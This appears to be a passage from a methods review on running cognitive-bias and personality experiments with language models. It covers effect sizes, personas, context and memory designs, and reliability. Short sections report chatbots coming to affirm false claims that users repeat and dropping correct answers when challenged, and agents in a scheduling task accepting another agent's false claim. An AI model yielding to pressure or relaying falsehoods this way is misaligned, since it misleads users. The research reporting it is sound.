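A small effect can look large when the differences between respondents are missing. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate from 1 to 10 how likely the defendant was to be guilty in six simplified Polish criminal cases. They varied whether the incriminating evidence came before or after the exonerating evidence. They collected 720 ratings from each model to match an earlier study in which 120 people gave 715 ratings.

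The F statistic in the table compares an effect with the scatter of the ratings around it. The last column, calculated from the F statistics, gives the approximate size of the shift, measured in standard deviations, after removing differences between cases.

| | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last | Shift (points) | F | Shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
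| People | 4.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 425 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 71 | 0.63 |

The order effect in GPT-5.2's ratings was less than a third the size of the effect in people's ratings, but its F statistic and standardized effect were larger because the model's ratings varied so little within each case. Bessis and colleagues correctly describe the model's order effect as much reduced, but a review that pooled standardized effects would rank it above the human effect.

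The same problem affects sample-size planning. A researcher who relied on GPT-5.2's shift and spread would recruit about 40 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With the spread of the human ratings, a shift of 0.4 points would require more than 500 per group.

Bessis and colleagues also repeated the test at a temperature of 0.2 to check whether temperature mattered. The average ratings for each case and condition correlated .996 with the original ones for GPT-4o and .989 for GPT-5.2. However, these correlations mostly reflect the large differences in apparent guilt among the six cases. For GPT-5.2, the correlation would have stayed above .99 even if the order effect had vanished at the lower temperature and nothing else had changed.

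### When samples of one model serve as the population

Scoring some experiments requires a population. In false consensus studies, people choose an option and estimate how many others would choose it too. They tend to overestimate how common their own choice is. Bose included this experiment in PsyAgentBench, the benchmark that reruns classic studies with and without naming them, and used repeated samples of one model as the "others".

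The effect reversed, with the samples underestimating how many others agreed with them by 3.8 to 18.5 points in every condition. The samples mostly made the same choice, so actual agreement was very high, but their estimates stayed near the modest majorities typical of people. Bose calls this population collapse and treats it as an artifact, because the estimates may have been reasonable for people and wrong only for copies of the model.

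The score depends on an arbitrary choice of temperature. Suppose 90% of the samples choose an option at temperature 1, and those samples estimate that 75% of others would choose it, which is 15 points too low. By the temperature formula, only 75% choose the option at temperature 2, so the same estimate is exactly right. Bose used a temperature of 0.7, which makes samples more alike than temperature 1 does, and didn't try other values. It would be better to score the estimates against an outside population, such as people in a survey, as Bose suggests.

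### Personas as participants

In 2023, Aher and colleagues found that the models failed to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, an early sign that simulated samples vary too little. In 2024, Park and colleagues reported that they couldn't analyze six of the 14 studies they reran on GPT-3.5, because the model gave nearly the same answer every time. The usual remedy is to give each call a different persona, such as a retired farmer or a young economist.

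Later work suggests that more detailed personas help less than researchers had hoped. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study of "digital twins", which are models prompted to answer as particular real people. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and the correlation between the two was at most about 0.2. The paper also cites work in which 68% to 83% of the effects that were absent in people were statistically significant in synthetic data. Low variation probably contributes to these false positives, because even a trivial shift can be significant when answers barely differ.

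Simple demographic labels have little effect on a model's answers. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), the answers of personas that varied in age, gender and student status differed only slightly. The same persona specification can also produce different patterns across models, as it did in a test described in *UnexpectedParrots* (2026). The researchers expected a weaker framing effect for economists than for laypeople, but only one model showed this difference.

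A persona can also be so strong that the experimental treatment makes no difference. In PsyAgentBench's reciprocity experiment, a scripted partner either did the model an unrequested favor or didn't, then asked for something costly. People are more likely to agree after a favor. The agreeable persona agreed 100% of the time and the disagreeable one about 0% of the time, with or without the favor. Only the versions without a persona could show an effect, and its direction varied between versions.

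If a researcher mixed the two personas equally, about half of the "participants" would agree to the request. The sample would look as varied as a divided human population, but the favor would not have changed anyone's answer. Matching the spread of human answers is therefore not enough, because the experiment must also be able to influence the answer each persona gives.

### Tuning a bias to human size

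Personas can also move a bias toward a chosen value. In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, Yee and Sharma (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, six investor profiles. One described an analytical investor who relies on expected values, and another described an investor who finds losses particularly painful. For each experiment, they simulated 100 investors per profile with each model. The table compares the rational profile with the most biased one.

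| Measure | Rational profile | Most biased profile | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Herding (following the crowd against one's own information) | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Extrapolation (expecting recent returns to continue) | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Anchoring (correlation between anchor and valuation) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Disposition ratio (selling winners relative to losers) | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.60 |

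A person with a loss aversion of 2.25 will accept a chance of losing $100 only if they have an equal chance of winning roughly $225 or more. The profiles moved this value from well below the human figure to well above it, so a milder profile could presumably match it. The same is true of herding and extrapolation.

Anchoring is different because the value was above the human one even under the rational profile, and the biased profile raised it further. Yee and Sharma rate the match for all four measures as "strong", which they define as within 20% of the human value, but the values under the most biased profiles exceed the human ones by 29% to 56%. The anchoring shift was only 0.06, but its reported effect size is 1.43 standard deviations, again because there was little spread.

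Yee and Sharma conclude that models have a "rationality bias" before calibration. But their baseline profile tells the model to be rational, so the low scores may partly reflect that instruction. A condition with no profile would be a fairer baseline.

They don't claim that the models share human psychology. They compare a model to a thermometer, which measures heat without replicating it, and argue that researchers can use profiles to set a bias precisely, which is impossible with people. Although that could be useful for simulations, a thermometer doesn't set the temperature it measures, whereas the profile sets the loss aversion that the experiment then measures. A match shows that the model can follow a description of a loss-averse investor, but not that the model was loss-averse beforehand or how loss-averse people are.

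Their outside test has a similar limit. They put the extrapolation value of 0.88 into a simulated stock market, and prices showed momentum (rises tended to follow rises). The average correlation between returns up to six months apart was 0.18, compared with 0.14 in real American stocks. The human value of 0.60 gave 0.12, which is closer to the real figure. The simulation provides little evidence about the language model because it shows how traders with a given value would affect prices, wherever that value came from.

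A match is informative when it predicts something the researcher didn't tune. For example, she could adjust a profile until loss aversion equals 2.25, freeze it, and test whether other biases also take human values. The disposition ratio suggests that these models would fail that test. People are 1.6 times as likely to sell a stock that has gained as one that has lost, and economists often explain this partly by loss aversion. The simulated investors' ratio was 0.21 under the most biased profile, up from 0.06, so they were still almost five times as likely to sell the losers. Yee and Sharma describe this as a weak match in the right direction, but only the change was in that direction, and the behavior was still the opposite of people's.

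### Counting each model as one participant

A researcher could instead treat each model as one participant and average its answers into a single score. If 20 models take the framing test, n is 20 no matter how many times each one answers. The standard error then reflects differences between models, as it must to support a claim about language models in general.

The difficulty is that models are not independently chosen members of a clear population. They learn from overlapping texts, and those from one developer often share data and training methods. Suppose the 20 models come from four developers, with five each, and scores within a developer's family correlate at .5. The usual correction gives

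20 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 6.7

so the 20 models provide about as much information as seven independent ones. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* suggests treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only. On that standard, Yee and Sharma's thousands of answers from four models can't support a general claim about language models.

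Different versions of a model could count as different participants or as one participant at different ages. Bessis and colleagues' results favor treating them as different until tests show otherwise. In half of their trials, respondents also rated the defendant's guilt after reading only the first part of the evidence. For GPT-4o, this extra rating raised the final one by 0.7 points when the exonerating evidence came last and by 1.3 points when the incriminating evidence did. For GPT-5.2, the changes were about zero and 0.3. People's final ratings fell by 0.5 when the exonerating evidence came last and rose by 0.4 when the incriminating evidence did.

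A court that plans to use one version of a model doesn't need to test a sample of models, but it has to repeat its tests when the version changes.

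## What the absence of persistent memory changes

By the last question of a 50-question experiment, a person remembers some of the earlier questions, roughly what she answered, and whether the test felt hard. A model has either no record of the earlier questions or an exact copy of them, depending on whether the researcher sends each question in a separate conversation or all of them in one.

### Fresh contexts and single contexts

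In a fresh-context design, the researcher sends each trial in a separate call, so the context window contains only that trial. In a single-context design, all trials run in one conversation, so the context window also contains every earlier question and answer.

| What carries over | Person | Fresh context for each trial | Single context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions and answers | Partly, and fading | Nothing | Everything, word for word |
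| Practice and feedback | Some, and part of it lasts | Nothing | Everything, until the conversation ends |
| Tiredness and boredom | Yes | No | No, but answers can drift as the text grows |

Psychologists like within-subject comparisons, in which the same person takes part in both conditions, because differences between people cancel out. But a participant who remembers the first condition may guess the purpose of the second, and shuffling the order only spreads that problem evenly across the conditions. A model that sees each condition in a fresh context carries nothing over from one to the other. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, point out that researchers can therefore measure bias in a single decision by a model, which is impossible with a person. The within-subject design adds less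 precision than it does in human experiments, though, because one model has no differences between participants to cancel out.

When both conditions appear in a single context, the model can make its answers consistent. Jhang tested this with problems like the Linda problem. For example, a man can't be more likely to drive a truck and belong to a birdwatching club than to drive a truck. Jhang asked for the probabilities either in separate calls or all in one. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings rated the combination 2.3 to 3.4 points higher, relative to the single statement, in separate calls than in one call. The choice of design can therefore change the size of a bias, even in models from late 2026.

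### What a conversation carries forward

A model's answers can drift within one conversation. In a *Scientific Reports* study described by Hedrih (2026) in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a row to seven models. GPT-3.5 affirmed three of the statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth, and it sometimes switched back and forth between agreeing and disagreeing. Each model gave 5,000 responses, and the share that affirmed a false statement ranged from 12.3% for GPT-3.5 to 0.08% (four responses) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

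If a user repeats a false claim 50 times in one conversation, such as that fungi are plants, the model's 50 answers are not independent. Once the model agrees, its agreement becomes part of the text it continues, so any later drift toward agreement may come from the user's repetition, the model's own earlier answers, or both.

The researchers also gave each model its false answers again in new conversations. Four of the seven models corrected all of them, according to *Study*, a news article from the researchers' university, the University of Arizona. For those four, the errors seem to have depended on the conversation and not on something false learned in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four errors, but four are too few to conclude much.

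All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026, but newer tests suggest that the problem persists. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models abandoned a significant share of their correct answers about climate when challenged.

Deleting text shows more directly how much an answer depends on it. In a scheduling task in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), some AI agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which another agent had accepted the claim and asked that agent again. With the full conversation in view, 58% of the answers were still false. After the researchers deleted the messages that a scoring method had rated influential, 2% were false. When they deleted the same number of random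 messages instead, 41% were false. Deleting only the most influential message left 50% of the answers false, because other messages repeated the claim.

An experimenter can remove a statement completely from a language model's context, which no psychologist can do with a participant's memory. But this deletion doesn't imitate human forgetting, because people often forget the source of a claim before the claim itself. Many psychologists think that losing the source contributes to the illusory truth effect, in which repeated statements seem truer. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reruns that experiment by repeating statements in a simulated Twitter feed within one conversation and then asking the model how true they are. The model can still read that each statement came from a tweet, while a person who saw it last week may find it familiar without remembering where it came from.

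### Anchors that stay in view

In most anchoring experiments, people give their estimate seconds after they consider the anchor, so they have little time to forget it. The difference between people and models matters more after a delay. Thomas Mussweiler found in 2001 that an anchor could still affect people's estimates a week later. If a researcher asks a model the comparison question in one call and the estimate question in another, its anchoring index has to be zero apart from chance, however prone it is to anchoring, because the second call doesn't include the anchor. When both questions are in one conversation, the anchor remains in the text however much comes between them.

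Researchers can test explanations of anchoring by controlling which text stays in a model's context. For example, they could prompt the model to list relevant facts alongside a question comparing the quantity with an anchor, then delete the question and the anchor, keep the facts, and ask for an estimate. If the estimates still shift toward the anchor, the recalled facts account for part of the effect, as selective accessibility predicts.

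A model's own earlier answer can also act as an anchor. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-8B estimate the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They compared estimates based on the patient's current data alone with estimates based on that data plus the model's previous assessment. Adding the previous assessment raised the estimates by 9.5 percentage points on average. It moved them further from the actual outcome in 46% of cases and closer in 30%.

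Zeng and Zhang then kept the patient's data the same and changed the earlier estimate they supplied. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points, an anchoring index of about 0.33. As with other anchors, some movement may be reasonable, since Qwen3-8B's AUROC without the earlier assessment was .545, barely better than chance. But the supplied number was arbitrary, and the average error also rose in the seven other models tested, all with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

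### Hindsight without forgetting

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning what happened, how predictable it was. In one standard experiment, people estimate the chances of several events, later learn which of them occurred, and try to recall their original estimates. They tend to remember giving higher estimates than they did for the events that occurred.

An experiment that asks people to recall their earlier estimates works only if they have partly forgotten them. A language model has no earlier estimate to recall if the question is asked in a fresh context. If both steps take place in the same context, the model can copy its estimate from earlier in the conversation, so a perfect score would show only that it can read the earlier text.

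Another version doesn't require recall. The researcher tells people the outcome, asks what they would have expected without knowing it, and compares their answers with those of people who were never told. Jhang ran this version on 90 short everyday situations, asking each question in a separate call. The model estimated the probability of an outcome either without being told what had happened or after being told and instructed to set it aside.

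Hindsight bias would make a model's estimates higher after it learns the outcome, but they were lower in all four configurations for which Jhang had planned a test (GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and the two Flash settings). Flash's estimates were lower by an average of about two points at its low reasoning setting and four at its high one. When Jhang kept the question but removed the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet 5.5's estimates rose by 3.9 points. The instruction may therefore have led the model to overcorrect, although Jhang's experiment can't establish why the estimates were lower.

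Christian and Mazor found a clearer case of overcorrection with a different kind of knowledge. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured how far the answers given with this information were from those given without it, in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of "yes"). The average distance for GPT-4.1 was 3.9, and it grew to 9.2 when the prompt asked what the model would have decided without knowing race and gender. For Qwen, it grew from 1.3 to 5.5.

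The instruction reduced some of the systematic differences between groups, but it also made both models much more likely to say yes. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 went from favoring men to favoring women. People are also poor at imagining that they don't know something, but a model can get the real blind answer by sending the edited question to a copy of itself with a fresh context.

That solution works only for facts in the prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, studied knowledge that models had acquired in training. They gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. Some of the events were resolved before the models' training data ended, and others afterwards. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both groups about equally well, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap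 between them.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of .136, compared with .204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier. The three reasoning models had a larger remaining gap than the other six, even though their written reasoning almost never mentioned later events.

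Knowledge from training pulled forecasts toward what had happened, while the judgments of Jhang's models moved away from the outcome stated in the prompt. Jhang also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who reported shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines. One possible explanation is that a model can overcorrect for an outcome stated in the prompt, but has nothing specific to correct for when the knowledge comes from training. The studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

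### Five estimates from one memory

Forgetting can also make guesses more accurate. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that the average of two guesses by the same person tends to be more accurate than either guess, and that the benefit is greater when the guesses are three weeks apart. By then the person has partly forgotten her first guess and may consider the question from scratch.

Jhang mainly tested whether models benefit from giving several estimates. The prompt asked for five estimates in one answer, each with a weight, and Jhang took the weighted average. Unlike guesses a person makes weeks apart, each estimate follows the earlier ones in the same text. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a single estimate of 2%. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. These look more like a range around one estimate than five separate attempts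 at the question.

A later experiment tested four other models on problems whose correct answers follow from the laws of probability. The average error was 5.1 points for a single estimate and 10.5 points for a weighted average of five estimates. An unweighted average of the same five estimates had almost the same error, so the weighting doesn't explain the difference.

Asking for five estimates also affected answers about known outcomes. When the prompt said that something had happened and then asked for its probability, the right answer was 100%. The five-estimate format raised gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points and lowered Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. No estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread among the five puts their average below 100%, which may explain part of gpt-oss-120b's error.

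Asking for one estimate in each of five fresh contexts would avoid this dependence, but it wouldn't reproduce the human benefit either, because averaging the estimates removes only sampling randomness.

### Confidence and feedback over a series

A person who struggles with the first ten questions may state lower confidence on the eleventh. A model that gets each question in a fresh context can't adjust this way, because it has no information about how the test is going. If people answer a hard set in sequence while a model answers each question separately, people have an extra clue to the set's difficulty, so comparing their hard-easy slope with the model's is unfair to the model. Xu and colleagues' method of showing ten questions together gives a model some of that information, which may be one reason the method helped GPT-4o.

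The context also determines how to interpret a model's estimate of its own score. In the picture-guessing game that Carnegie Mellon University describes, Gemini predicted that it would identify about ten of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4. Such an estimate is a failure to assess past guesses only if those guesses are still in the model's context window; otherwise it is another prediction. Even when the context includes the guesses, it doesn't record the hesitation and effort that help a person sense that a test is going badly.

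In experiments on learning from feedback, a model can learn from earlier trials only if they are included in its prompt. It can then count every success and failure, while a person has to rely on a rough impression. A bias that comes from overweighting recent or memorable results may disappear because the model has a complete record, even if it would misjudge the same results from a partial one.

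A model with a complete record can still respond more strongly to bad news than to good news. When Zeng and Zhang held the earlier assessment fixed and made a patient's breathing data much worse, Qwen3-8B's risk estimate rose by 45 points. An equally strong improvement lowered it by only 26 points. Many estimates had more room to rise than to fall, which explains part of the difference, but some of it remained after correcting for this.

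### Test-retest reliability

Psychologists often check for a trait by giving people the same test twice, weeks apart, and correlating the scores. A high correlation suggests a stable trait because people's moods and circumstances have changed between tests. The wait also gives people time to forget their first answers, which they might otherwise repeat.

Repeating a test on a model in a fresh context changes nothing except the random sampling. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least .965 between runs and notes that this is fundamentally different from human test-retest reliability. Averaging makes such figures easy to reach. If single runs correlate at r across models, averages of n runs correlate at

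nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = .5, averaging 15 runs gives a correlation of .94.

A model's average over many questionnaire items can be stable even when its answers to single items are not. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three items twice with identical prompts. Their two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases and correlated at .55. For averages over 35 other repeated items, the correlation across models was .915.

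*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* still recommends repeating tests, even at temperature 0, because small numerical differences and unannounced updates can change the answers. It also warns about caching, in which a provider's software reuses stored results. These checks show whether a measurement is repeatable, but researchers have to vary the circumstances themselves to learn whether a tendency persists across them. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* rewords items and reverses the answer options. A closer equivalent of retesting a person on a new occasion would be to give the same test after each of many unrelated conversations, such as one about a recipe and one about a tax form, and check whether the models' scores stay in the same order.

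### Assistants with stored memory

Some assistants save notes about earlier conversations and add the relevant notes to the context window of a new conversation. Such an assistant can carry an anchor or an estimate from one week to the next, which makes delayed experiments possible.

The memory of an assistant that saves notes still differs from a person's. Software determines what is saved and when it is retrieved, a saved number doesn't gradually fade, and users can read, edit or delete the notes. If a note keeps a conclusion but not the reasons for it, the assistant is in much the same position as Qwen3-8B with its earlier risk estimate, and may give the old conclusion too much weight.

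Stored memory also changes what counts as the participant. A hundred users' assistants may run on one model and give different answers because their notes differ. That variation partly reflects differences among the users, and treating the assistants as a hundred independent participants would confuse those differences with the model's own tendencies. The participant is better defined as the model together with its notes and the software that selects them. A researcher who wants to test the model alone should turn the memory off, since it could also carry information from one trial into the next.

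A long context is a fair substitute for human memory in a short series, where people forget little, but a poor one when forgetting produces the effect, as in the recall version of the hindsight experiment. Researchers could imitate forgetting by replacing a model's earlier estimate of 62% with "fairly likely", revealing the outcome, and asking for the original number. If the answers moved toward the outcome, the model would be reconstructing a vague record in a biased way, as people do. But the researcher would have chosen how much the model forgot, so the size of the effect couldn't be compared with people's.

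It may be easier to change the human side of the comparison by letting people keep a written record of every question and answer and consult it at any time. They would still get tired, but they would have the same information as a model with a single context, so any remaining difference would be less likely to come from memory.

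## Whether different tasks reveal one stable trait

A model can show the same anchoring effect on every run of one test and none on another test, so calling the effect a trait requires evidence from several tasks. Psychologists who looked for such evidence in people found that an effect almost everyone shows can be nearly useless for measuring how people differ.

### Large effects and unstable rankings

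In the Stroop task, people name the color of a word's ink, and they take longer if the word names another color. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) cites a large project in which every attempt to repeat this experiment succeeded. But *Reliability and statistical power* (2026) explains that when the same people are measured twice, their two scores often match poorly.

Hedge and colleagues trace the puzzle to two meanings of "reliable". Experimenters use the word for an effect that keeps appearing in group averages. Researchers who study differences between people use it for a test that keeps ranking them in the same order, and calculate it as

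reliability = V(people) / [V(people) + V(sessions) + V(error)]

where V(people) is the variance between people, V(sessions) comes from changes that affect everyone, such as practice, and V(error) is the remaining random variation. An experiment works best when everyone responds alike, because the average is then precise. But if everyone responds alike, V(people) is small and so is the reliability.

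The table shows two invented anchoring tasks, leaving out changes between sessions.

| | Average index | Spread of people's true indices (SD) | Random error (SD) | Average effect (in SDs) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.2 | .10 |
| Task B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.3 | .80 |

Task A would produce an anchoring effect in any laboratory, but the differences between people's scores would be mostly random error, so it would be a poor way to find the people most prone to anchoring. Task B has a small average effect but ranks people well by how prone they are to anchoring.

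*Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) argues that low reliability also affects comparisons between groups. In standard deviations, the observed difference between groups equals the true difference multiplied by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of .25, a true gap of 0.8 between reasoning models and chat models would be measured as 0.4.

### Anchoring as a trait in people

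Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, asked 78 people 18 varied questions, such as the height of the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain. Each anchor was the true value multiplied or divided by 1.8. The researchers excluded one question because of a mistake in its unit. The anchors shifted estimates on 14 of the other 17, even though the instructions had explained anchoring and asked people to resist it.

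The researchers then scored each person's susceptibility in four ways and calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well a person's results on different questions agree. Psychologists usually want an alpha of at least .70. Alpha was .15 for one score and zero or below for the other three.

Seventy-eight people is a small sample, but *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from 41 studies with 9,825 participants. A person's susceptibility on one question correlated only about .13 with their susceptibility on another. At that correlation, averaging over 17 questions should still give a usable score, with a reliability (alpha) of about .70. Weber and Röseler used 17 questions and found almost no reliability, perhaps because they had deliberately chosen questions from very different areas.

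Some studies in the meta-analysis had higher reliability, but Röseler and colleagues doubt that most of these measured anchoring. If all the anchors are high, a person who tends to give high estimates looks strongly anchored on every question.

They also reject a procedure in which people make an estimate, see a number and then revise, even though it produces fairly reliable scores. They argue that the first estimate acts as a second anchor, so the score measures how much weight people give to advice compared with their own opinion. The same objection applies when a researcher lets a model answer, shows it a number and asks again.

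Röseler and colleagues consider several explanations for the low reliability. Susceptibility to anchoring may not be a trait, it may change quickly, or other differences between people may hide it. Anchoring may also affect everyone equally, in which case it would be a stable human tendency but couldn't be used to rank people. Because researchers have not established stable differences between people, a claim that a model shares "the human trait" of anchoring can refer only to the common tendency.

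### Framing and overconfidence

Other biases are easier to measure if the task is well designed. In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Berthet (2021) tested several measures in France, then redesigned some of them for new participants.

| Measure | Average effect (in SDs) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Framing, same story in both versions | 0.23 | .15 |
| Framing, different stories | 1.05 | .74 |
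| Overconfidence, general knowledge | 0.68 | .36 |
| Overconfidence, reasoning problems | 0.39 | .81 |
| Sunk cost, first set | 2.76 | .35 |
| Sunk cost, second set | 2.99 | .08 |

In the first framing test, people read the same four stories twice, once framed as gains and once as losses. Berthet suspected that they noticed the repetition and tried to be consistent. The second test had eight pairs and changed the story between versions, for example from a runaway self-driving car to a derailing train. Both the framing effect and its reliability rose. The same change might help when a model sees both versions in one conversation.

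For overconfidence, the average effect fell while reliability more than doubled. In the first test, people's confidence was already consistent (.78) but their accuracy was not (.25), because a general-knowledge quiz covers many unrelated facts. The reasoning problems measured accuracy much more reliably. Part of the improvement may come from the participants, who were older and more educated than the students in the first test. However, the overconfidence score is confidence minus accuracy, so it can rank people consistently just because it ranks their ability consistently.

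The sunk-cost effect is doubtful, although its figures look like the clearest case of a huge effect with poor reliability. The effect is measured as the distance between the average answer and 1, the lowest point on a six-point scale. Random answers would average 3.5, and the actual averages were 3.73 and 3.61.

*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (2023), a review of 108 studies, reports more encouraging results for bias tasks in general. Most of the reliability estimates it found were above .70, although those for framing and sunk cost were repeatedly low. Many biases had only a single-question test, so researchers couldn't check whether answers were consistent, and they didn't always report reliability when they could have.

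### Whether people's biases go together

If people had a general tendency to be biased, those prone to one bias would be prone to others. In *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015) tested 243 students for seven biases, including anchoring, overconfidence and sunk cost, and found correlations below .20 between them. The students' scores on intelligence tests were only weakly related to the biases.

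Low correlations can simply mean that the measures are poor, because

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Correlations between tasks are weak even when the measures are reliable, which is evidence against a general trait. Low reliability could hide a relation in Berthet's first study, where framing had a reliability of .15 and sunk cost .35, so even a perfect relation between them would have appeared as a correlation of about .23. But most of the scales that Teovanović and colleagues used had reliabilities above .70, so an observed correlation of .20 between two of them implies a true one below .29. Berthet's improved measures of framing, overconfidence and outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) all had reliabilities of at least .74, and their correlations with one another ranged from −.10 to .08.

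Even different versions of one task may not be interchangeable. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) wrote two versions of a survey with 13 bias tasks and collected answers from 1,279 people. Scores on the tasks within each version were only weakly related, and the pattern of correlations differed between the two versions.

Finding anchoring in a model gives little reason to expect framing effects or overconfidence in it. Researchers who conclude that models share "human cognitive biases" in general are treating these biases as a single tendency, which they aren't in people either.

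### A test for models, with invented numbers

Campbell and Fiske devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix for tests of people. It can also show whether a model's scores reflect a bias or the format of the questions. Suppose a researcher tests 60 unrelated models for anchoring and framing. Each test comes in two formats, one with lettered options and one in which the model replies in a conversation. The numbers in the table are invented. Those in parentheses are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations across models.

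| | Anchoring, options | Framing, options | Anchoring, conversation | Framing, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, options | (.85) | | | |
| Framing, options | .62 | (.82) | | |
| Anchoring, conversation | .21 | .12 | (.80) | |
| Framing, conversation | .10 | .24 | .58 | (.84) |

The two anchoring tests, one with lettered options and one in conversation, correlate only .21 with each other, while anchoring and framing correlate about .60 when they share a format. A model's anchoring score with lettered options therefore predicts its framing score in that format better than it predicts its anchoring score in conversation. A researcher who used only one test would have no reason to suspect this, because the reliabilities are good.

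Tests that share neither bias nor format have a correlation of about .11, which could reflect general ability. Sharing a bias adds about .11, and sharing a format adds about .49. If these influences add up, format accounts for roughly half of the variation in scores and bias for roughly a tenth. Evidence for a stable trait would be high correlations between the two anchoring tests and low correlations between tests of different biases in the same format.

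### Separating a bias from ability and obedience

Two anchoring tasks can agree across models simply because more capable models know more of the answers. To check, researchers can remove the part of the agreement that a measure of ability, g, explains:

r(ab without g) = (r_ab − r_ag × r_bg) / √[(1 − r_ag²)(1 − r_bg²)]

If tasks a and b correlate .50 with each other and each correlates −.70 with ability, controlling for ability reduces the correlation between them to (.50 − .49) / .51, or about .02. Ability therefore explains almost all of it.

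In the results that Huang, Bie and colleagues reported for 11 models released by 2025, the anchoring index on the two-step questions correlates about .69 with the share of questions on which an irrelevant number changed the answer. This correlation is weak evidence of a separate anchoring trait, because the smallest models scored high on both measures and the largest scored low on both. Among the four models with seven or eight billion parameters, the correlation is about −.2, though four models are too few to settle the question. Erratic answers, which raise both scores, could also contribute to the overall correlation.

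Ordinary performance tests have the same problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the usual statistical methods for inferring abilities from test scores fail on language models because size predicts almost everything, so the main "ability" they extract from many benchmarks largely reflects parameter count. The thesis proposes a method in which size predicts abilities, and abilities predict scores with measurement error. On a large set of public results, this method removed the dominant size factor and predicted scores on new kinds of tasks better than an earlier method that extracts abilities from benchmark scores without allowing for measurement error.

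Researchers could adapt the method to biases, but they would have to decide what to correct for. If larger models really are less prone to anchoring, correcting for size would remove part of that real difference along with the confound. It would be better to compare models on questions where they know equally little.

A bias score can also reflect how well a model follows instructions. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave two personality questionnaires to 18 models, all now old. They combined 50 short biographies, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes", with different instructions and answer formats to make 1,250 versions of each questionnaire. They then checked whether a model's scores for the same trait, such as extraversion, agreed across the two questionnaires, and whether they agreed more closely than scores for different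 traits did.

Some models gave consistent results across questionnaires, and the evidence was stronger for larger models and those trained to follow instructions. But the variation in scores came from giving the same model different prompts. The agreement shows that a model can follow a description consistently from one questionnaire to the next, which is useful for simulating characters, but not that the model has a personality of its own or that one model is more extraverted than another.

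### Looking for the human structure in models

In people, answers to a good questionnaire fall into groups, called factors. Someone who agrees that she makes the first move in social situations will probably also agree that she makes friends in new places. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, tested whether models' answers form the same groups. They gave 365 people and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of GPT-4) a questionnaire on six personality dimensions and another on "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty. They collected 401 responses from each model at varying temperatures.

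The newer GPT-4 version gave the same answer to some questions every time, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait questionnaire had too little in common to analyze. On the personality questionnaire, the expected six factors fitted people's answers only moderately well. When the researchers derived the factors from the data instead, they mostly made sense for the people but mostly did not for the models. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreement counts against the trait. One likely cause is a tendency to agree or disagree with statements regardless of their content.

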